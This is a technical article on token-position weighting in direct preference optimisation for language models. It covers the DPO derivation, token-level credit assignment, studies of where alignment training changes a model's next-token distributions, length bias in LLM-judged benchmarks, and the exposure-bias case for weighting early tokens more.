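# Token-position weighting in preference optimisation for language models

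## How preference optimisation scores a response token by token

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that follows training on a large body of text and on example answers. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better response in each pair. Developers use it to make chat models more helpful and less harmful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, scores a response by adding up one term for each of its tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. Every term counts the same, wherever its token appears in the response. Token-position weighting multiplies each term by a factor that depends on the token's position, usually so that the opening of the response counts for more.

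### From the next token to the whole response

A language model takes a text and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that that token comes next. Basic training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. *Q-SFT* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes such a model as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, which maps the tokens so far to a distribution over the next token. To produce a response, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

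Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$ a response of $T$ tokens, with $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Any training objective that contains the log-probability of a response therefore contains a sum over its tokens.

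### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "loss"). To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between the scores:

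$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

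Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model on the pairs and then trained the language model to earn a high reward under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

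Their own method starts from the same objective and removes the reward model. For any reward function, the best policy under the penalty has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

which is the reference model with extra probability on high-reward responses. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

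$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Now put the trained model in the place of the optimal one, and let $\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of a response. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

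$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the result to supervised learning, since the preference data train the policy directly, without a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty still enters implicitly through the reference model, whose log-probabilities are part of Δ.

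The gradient tells what one training step does. Write $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(x,y)$ for the reward that the trained model implies. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed term on the right raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front sets the size of this update. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and every pair gets a factor of ½. The factor rises towards 1 for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and falls towards 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin, which then hardly contribute to training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without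 this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. For the model to express an 88% preference, the quantity inside σ must reach 2, so the values of Δ for the two responses must differ by 2/β. That difference is 20 with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and 4 with β = 0.5, the paper's setting for summarising Reddit posts. A small β thus goes with a large departure from the reference model. The loss is the same whether a difference of 20 comes from slight changes at each of 300 tokens or from big changes at five of them.

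### A weight in front of every token

The chain rule splits both Δ terms of the loss into tokens. The log-ratio of the token at position $t$ is

$$\rho_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is positive if training has made the token more probable after the same preceding text, and negative if less. Now put a position weight $w_t$ in front of each log-ratio and call the difference of the two sums the margin:

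$$M = \sum_{t=0}^{|y_w|-1} w_t\, \rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{|y_l|-1} w_t\, \rho_t(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M)\big].$$

When $w_t = 1$ at every position, the sums equal the log-probabilities of whole responses, and the loss is exactly DPO's. Other weights give other direct alignment methods, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets $w_t = \gamma^t$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so the weight shrinks with each token.

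A weight acts in two places, as the gradient of the general loss makes plain:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta M)\Big(\sum_t w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big].$$

A token's weight scales the gradient on that token and, through $M$, helps determine when the pair as a whole stops contributing. The same change by the model therefore reduces the loss much less at a token with a tiny weight than at a heavily weighted one.

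A response's total weight is the sum of its token weights. In DPO, this equals the number of tokens, so the opening of a long response has only a small share of the total, such as about 3% for the first ten tokens of a 305-token response.

### Each token as an action

The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action with a single reward, a setup known in reinforcement learning as a contextual bandit problem. A language model, however, writes its response one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same loss can also be derived by treating each token as a separate action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. The first state is the prompt, and the end-of-text token leads to the last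 one. Each action may bring a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the sums of these rewards for the two responses.

Two functions do the work in the proof. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward, net of the penalty, that one can expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity once the policy has committed itself to the token $a$. They obey

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

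Take the logarithm of the left equation and insert the right one:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is β times the log-ratio of a single token. The right side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change it makes in the expected future reward, or value. A token that has no immediate reward but raises the value from 3 to 4 has an advantage of 1. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs. The value of the finished text is zero, and the value of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ did. This leaves the DPO loss, which weights all tokens equally. The pairwise cancellation depends on equal weights, so unequal weights can move the optimum.

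An advantage always compares a token with what some policy would do on average, and the choice of policy matters. The formula above uses the optimal policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, use the reference model instead, taking over a result from an earlier token-level variant of DPO:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

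The added term depends only on the preceding text, so log-ratios rank the candidate tokens after any given text in the same order as advantages do. But the two responses in a pair diverge after a few tokens at most, and from then on their log-ratios have different baselines.

An annotator reads two complete responses and picks one, so the labels don't record which tokens led to the choice, and this mathematics cannot supply that information. Suppose a four-token response has a total reward of 2 and its rival has a total of 0. Token rewards of 2, 0, 0, 0 and of 0, 0, 0, 2 both give an 88% probability that the annotator prefers the four-token response, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state, changes neither the preferences nor the optimal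 policy.

At least in principle, preference labels can determine per-token log-ratios more fully than per-token rewards. Labels on every possible pair of responses would determine the best distribution over whole responses and therefore, by the chain rule, each next-token distribution. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the margin can be distributed across the tokens in almost any way, and the inductive biases of the network and the optimiser determine which distribution results.

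Rafailov and colleagues found some evidence that DPO identifies the right tokens. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then compared a correct summary of a post about a job offer with a copy that changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios marked the erroneous words and stayed much the same elsewhere. But they show only a handful of colour-coded texts, don't count how often the log-ratios marked the right tokens, and call the evidence qualitative. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They accept that DPO can in theory reach the optimal token-level policy, but argue that labels for whole responses are too sparse a signal to get there in practice. Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe DPO's assignment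 of credit to single tokens as indirect, and regard long responses as the worst case.

### Measuring change at each position

A log-ratio concerns the one token that stands in the text. To find out how far training has moved a model at some position, one has to compare the full next-token distributions of the two models there. The per-position KL divergence does this and averages over many texts:

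$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of two tokens. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. With the two models swapped it is 0.51, so figures from different papers are comparable only if both computed it in the same direction. It also matters which model wrote the texts. And at late positions the average covers long responses only, because the short ones have already ended.

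The KL divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of the divergences $D_t$ at each token, as Rafailov and colleagues note in describing their measurements. If the responses come from the trained model, the penalty in the RLHF objective is β times this sum, so it weights a unit of divergence equally at the first token and the two-hundredth. If a trained model differs from its reference mainly in one part of the response, the penalty's weighting cannot be the reason.

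The probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which Rafailov and colleagues explain using the swapped direction of the KL divergence. The log-ratio, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, is the negative of this divergence, so it starts at zero and becomes negative once the models differ. Many developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. These responses are therefore typical of the reference model and lose probability as the trained model moves away from it. The margin still grows because the rejected responses lose more.

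### Training data and benchmarks

In the original recipe for DPO, both responses of a pair come from the reference model, which is the model about to be trained. Researchers call such data on-policy, and they call data written by other models off-policy. (In the rest of reinforcement learning, "on-policy" requires fresh samples throughout training, but here one round of sampling beforehand is enough.) Off-policy pairs are easier to get, since anyone can download them, but the trained model might never have written such text. For off-policy pairs, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text.

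Many experiments on position weights use *UltraFeedback*, a dataset from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The 255,864 responses yield 340,025 pairs, and the average response has 305 tokens. Shao and colleagues use the original responses for off-policy training and new responses from the model being trained for on-policy training. The labels apply to whole responses and come from GPT-4, although some papers, including that of Xiao and colleagues, call them human. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone chose the response humans preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four datasets with human labels.

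The benchmarks also rely on language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, supplies a baseline answer to each and also judges, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. It favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero. The predicted result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would fare if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They tested it by asking models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible:

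| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed (%) | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, the correction removes most or all of the effect. For the two models at the bottom, a swing of about 12 points remains, hardly less than before. Part of that swing may reflect real differences in the answers, since a request for detail changes their content as well as their length. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for the difference was 0.07.

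Arena-Hard uses harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sorted them by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate their quality and kept 500. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The plain score again rewards length: when Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With a correction for length and formatting, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo ranks OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters do, and Anthropic's lower. This matters for any model trained on UltraFeedback, because the judge belongs to the same family as the dataset's annotator.

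Judges of this kind are still a fair substitute for people on many questions. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another when comparing summaries, although under a simple prompt it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than they did. But a change to training that alters the length of answers can raise one score and lower another. When Xiao and colleagues made such a change to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, its answers became about a fifth shorter. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, while its raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and its Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%.

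## Where in a response alignment training changes the model

Since 2023, several groups have compared chat models, token by token, with the models they were trained from. On ordinary, harmless prompts, the average difference is usually largest in the first tokens of the response and smaller after that. Shao and colleagues cite this pattern as their reason for giving early tokens more weight. The pattern comes partly from training and partly from the way these comparisons work.

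### Ranking a chat model's tokens under its base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how far chat models depart from their base models, which have only been pretrained on a large body of text. They collected 1,000 instructions from nine datasets and had a chat model answer each one by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the preceding tokens, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a token unshifted if it ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

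When Lin and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. They also tested Vicuna 7B, which derives from Llama 2, and Mistral 7B Instruct, both trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They report a shifted share of 5–7% for all three chat models, although their own figures for Llama 2 imply 7.8%. The project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives about 5–8%.

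Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Hello" at the start of an answer, "Here" before a list, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" in warnings and refusals. Most words that carried information were unshifted, including "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer. Some shifted tokens came later in the response, including the frequent "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which chat models like Llama 2's use to begin a closing reminder.

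Lin and colleagues plotted three averages by token position. The KL divergence between the base and chat models fell along the response. The probability that the base model gave to the chat model's token rose, coming close to 1 towards the end, and the base model's average rank for that token dropped below 5 soon after the fifth position. They concluded that alignment matters more for early tokens and mainly teaches style, while the knowledge comes from the base model. In support, they showed that base models given a system prompt and three well-styled example answers could match some chat models on their benchmark without further training.

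The three curves are less independent than they look. When the chat model is almost certain of its next token, its KL divergence from the base model is close to the negative logarithm of the base model's probability for that token. A base probability of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 2.3, and 0.9 gives about 0.1, so a rise in base probability largely implies a fall in KL divergence.

Ranks can also stay the same while probabilities change. Suppose the base model gives its top token 0.4 and the chat model gives the same token 0.99. The position counts as unshifted, although the KL divergence there is about 0.86 if the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. So a shifted share of 5–8% doesn't mean that training left the other positions unchanged.

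*The Imitation Game* (2026), a paper on reasoning data built from code, repeats the count with newer models on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, with similar results. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. The changes were smaller after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another.

### The effect of DPO alone

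Lin and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models, so their figures reflect all the training in between. A position weight in DPO affects only the last part of that training, which Shao and colleagues studied separately. They trained the instruct versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Mistral-NeMo (12 billion) with DPO and plotted the KL divergence between each model before and after. In all three, the divergence was highest over the first tokens and declined gradually along the response.

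These instruct models could already follow instructions, though their developers haven't fully disclosed whether the models had also gone through RLHF. Training a working assistant further therefore also produces the early peak, so the peak doesn't come only from a raw text predictor learning to answer questions.

Shao and colleagues infer that the benefits of alignment come mostly from optimising the initial tokens. But their curve measures how much the distribution changed and doesn't measure benefits. Their main text also doesn't state which model wrote the scored responses, which direction of the divergence they computed, or whether the DPO models came from their on-policy or off-policy runs. These details can all change the shape of such a curve.

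### How many continuations remain open

A different measurement avoids comparing the two models on the same text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many next tokens a model effectively chooses from. They start from the entropy of the next-token distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty, average it over the $N$ tokens of a response and take the exponential:

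$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} H_t\Big), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

They call $B$ the branching factor. It is 12 for a model that always chooses evenly among 12 tokens, and 1 for a model that is always certain. They computed it over successive windows of five tokens to track how it changes along a response, sampling 50 responses per prompt. Each model continued its own text.

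For Llama 3 70B and similar models, the base version's branching factor was typically two to five times that of the aligned version. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where alignment could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2. Each model was continuing its own text, so a shared preceding text can't have caused this early gap.

The branching factor also fell along the response in base models, which have had no alignment training. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's text with an equally long block of random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at that point and then declined again, in both base and aligned models. They attribute the decline to the model's conditioning on its own growing text. Alignment lowers the branching factor throughout the response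 and makes its early decline steeper. A token's position matters mainly because it reflects how much of its own text the model can already condition on.

Yang and colleagues also investigated which stage of training causes the narrowing, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. They prompted the models for stories and averaged the figures over whole responses.

| Model or pipeline | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
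|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% reduction | 20.5% reduction |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 14.9% reduction | 25.6% reduction |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | from 4.05 to 2.35 | from 2.35 to 2.17 |

In two of the three cases, supervised fine-tuning contributed much more than DPO. A comparison of a base model with a chat model may therefore mostly show the effect of supervised fine-tuning, where a position weight in DPO doesn't apply.

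### Models that reason at length

The responses behind these early curves were mostly ordinary chat answers. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, using a program that checks the final answer and rewards correct ones. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues compared such models with their base models. They mainly studied two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one (SimpleRL) with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a looser variant without a KL penalty. Each model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and Meng and colleagues scored these responses under both the trained model and the base model.

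They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}}).$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Some of these values are due to truncation, because the comparison kept only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7. If the models before and after training both give the same token a probability above 0.7, only that token remains and the divergence is exactly zero, even if training raised its probability from 0.75 to 0.99. The changes remained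 sparse with other cut-offs or estimates of the full distributions.

For both models, the average divergence was highest near the beginning of the response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. Meng and colleagues connect the early peak with high-level choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise with the format of the answer and the decision to stop. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had the same pattern. The early concentration therefore carries over to long reasoning on average, but it describes single responses poorly, because large divergences occurred sporadically throughout the sequence and the spread around the average was wide.

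Meng and colleagues also plot position differently from the chat studies, dividing each token's position by the length of the response. The first 1% of a 4,000-token response is 40 tokens, as long as a short chat answer, so a peak at the start of their plot could reflect high divergence over dozens of tokens rather than only the first five.

The divergence also depends on how the model learned to reason. Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model produced higher divergence throughout the response, still with a peak near the start. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B, training one copy with GRPO and others on a larger model's solutions. They trained all the copies only on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics (MATH-500) and ordinary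 instructions (IFEval). The GRPO model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval. For one of the fine-tuned models, trained on solutions without long reasoning, the figures were 0.372 and 0.283.

Huan and colleagues also plotted rank shifts against position. In the GRPO model only a few positions shifted, each by fewer than ten ranks, whereas the fine-tuned models had large shifts at many positions throughout the response. When the task was to write a resignation email, 14 tokens changed rank in the GRPO model's answer and 158 in a fine-tuned model's answer. The fine-tuned model had learned to interrupt itself with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" where the base model would not, so the two models differed wherever an interruption was possible.

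Reasoning models show a similar pattern in their branching factor. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary Llama 3 chat models, cutting the responses to the same length for each comparison. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every length, so their narrower range of continuations is not just a result of writing longer responses.

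### What makes the curves fall

In the studies by Lin, Meng and Huan and their colleagues, the base model and the trained model receive the same preceding text, which the trained model wrote. By the twentieth token, the base model is continuing nineteen tokens of aligned text. Lin and colleagues observed that, after the words "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can fluently produce the answer by itself. Two models could continue any given opening in the same way and differ only in their first word, with one nearly always starting with "Yes" and the other with "No". Their divergence would be large at the first position and zero everywhere else, yet their full responses would contradict each other throughout. A low divergence at a late position therefore means that the base model would continue the trained model's text in much the same way, not that it would have produced a similar text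 from the start.

Late tokens are also easier to predict. Where both models give nearly all the probability to the same token, their distributions nearly coincide, and training would have to overturn that choice to separate them. Meng and colleagues found that positions with a low divergence were mostly those where the models had little uncertainty, though DAPO sometimes overrode confident predictions of the base model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a paper on finding differences in behaviour between models, corrects for this by dividing the KL divergence at each token by the sum of the two models' entropies. For example, if an early position has a divergence of 0.6 and entropies of 2 and 1, and a late one has a divergence of 0.06 and entropies of 0.2 and 0.1, the raw divergence falls tenfold but the ratio is 0.2 at both. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Shao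 and colleagues plot such a ratio against position, so it is unclear how much of their early peaks would remain after this correction.

Where the two models differ also depends on the text used to compare them. A response from the preference dataset may open in a way that the trained model would never choose and continue in a style that training has suppressed. The models could then differ at late positions where they show little difference on the trained model's own text.

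Reversing the direction of the divergence affects the start of the response most. Suppose the reference model gives 12 tokens equal probability, and the trained model gives one of them 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other eleven. The divergence is 2.40 with the trained model first and 3.94 with the reference model first. If further training raises the preferred token's probability to 0.999, the divergences become 2.47 and 6.05. The second keeps growing as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero. According to Yang and colleagues, training discards most options at the start of the response, so putting the reference model first raises the early peak in divergence.

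Averaging can even produce a decline that no single response has. For example, half of the responses in a test set might have 20 tokens and a divergence of 0.5 at every position, while the other half have 300 tokens and a divergence of 0.1 at every position. The average would be 0.3 for the first 20 positions and 0.1 after that, because only the long responses remain. Dividing each position by the response's length, as Meng and colleagues do, keeps all responses in the average to the end, but it aligns the tenth token of a short answer with the hundredth token of one ten times as long.

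The tokens where divergence is highest can account for less than half of the total change. For example, if the divergence is 1 at each of the first 10 tokens and 0.05 at each of the next 290, the first 10 contribute 10 to the total and the other 290 contribute 14.5.

### From a large change to a large weight

Shao and colleagues found that early tokens changed most under standard DPO, which gives them no extra emphasis. This could mean that early tokens matter most and deserve more weight, or that they already get enough training and later tokens get too little. Even a perfectly measured early peak would fit both readings, so it wouldn't settle how to weight the tokens.

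Equal token weights don't produce equal changes. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's raw score for that token is $1 - \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.3 and 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. Training therefore adjusts the scores of unlikely tokens more, and these tokens are more common early in a response. This alone would concentrate some of the change there, whether or not the early tokens make the response better.

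To find out which changes matter, Meng and colleagues exchanged tokens between the base and trained models during generation. The base model wrote a response, but wherever the two models' distributions diverged by more than a threshold, the next token was drawn from the trained model. They also ran the reverse experiment, inserting tokens from the base model into the trained model's responses. The table shows the number of tokens that actually changed and the accuracy on AIME 2024.

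| Training | Direction of exchange | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | trained tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 |
| SimpleRL | base tokens into trained responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| DAPO | trained tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 |
| DAPO | base tokens into trained responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |

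A small share of the tokens accounted for nearly all of the gain from training. Meng and colleagues also limited the number of exchanges and let the original model finish the response alone. Exchanges happen in the order of the text, so a limit of ten leaves only the ten earliest. The first few exchanges measurably improved accuracy, but it kept rising steadily as the limit rose, so the opening alone does not explain the gain. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that early tokens are inherently dominant, since a small edit can change the rest of the response. The experiment covers only mathematics, where a response has one correct result, and chat answers may behave differently.

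They then tried the step from measured change to training weight directly. In DAPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they multiplied each token's learning signal by

$$w_t = 1 + s\big(\sigma(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is an estimate of how much the latest update had changed the model at that token, and $s$ sets the strength of the effect. A positive α favours tokens that are changing a lot, and a negative α favours tokens that are changing little. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three training runs, accuracy was 42.5% without the weights, 45.1% with extra emphasis on large changes and 44.9% with extra emphasis on small ones. These weights act on reinforcement learning and follow the latest update, not the distance from the base model, so the result doesn't carry over to DPO automatically. But two opposite weightings gave almost the same gain,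 so the size of the change at a token was no guide to whether that token needed more weight or less.

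## The argument that early tokens matter more

How far training changes a position cannot settle how much weight that position should get, so supporters of early weighting also argue from the way language models write. A model produces its response from left to right and cannot go back to correct a token. Shao and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both build on this fact. Their case has five steps:

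1. Each token becomes part of the text on which the model conditions all later tokens.
2. The model is least certain of its choices at the start of a response.
3. Early errors carry forward, because the model continues from them.
4. A sum with equal weights drowns the few early terms among hundreds of later ones.
5. Training should therefore give early tokens more weight.

Each token conditions the later ones, but the rest of the argument needs evidence. Accepting that errors spread also doesn't require weighting tokens by position. Nguyen and colleagues warn that small early errors can cascade through a long response, but their remedy is a preference model for the next token after every prefix, with a discount factor of 1.

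### Exposure bias and the growth of errors

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it generates, it continues its own text instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token may lead the model into a context unlike any in its training data, where a second odd token becomes more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treated the problem as one of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. Teacher forcing corresponds to behaviour cloning, where the learner sees only the situations that the expert got into. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed behaviour cloning in 2010. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average error per step in the expert's situations, $T$ the number of steps, and $R$ the regret, which is the learner's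 total extra loss when it acts alone. Then

$$T\epsilon \;\le\; R \;\le\; T^2\epsilon.$$

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each. In the best case, slips stay isolated and the model spoils 0.1 tokens on average. In the worst case, each slip also spoils every token after it, and the expected number rises to about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5. A slip at the first token then spoils all 100 tokens, while a slip at the last token spoils only that one.

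This argument is the clearest reason to give early tokens more weight, but it supports a weight proportional to the remaining length. Halfway through a 300-token response, such a weight is still half its initial value, while a weight multiplied by 0.98 at each token has fallen to $0.98^{150}$, or about 0.05, of its initial value.

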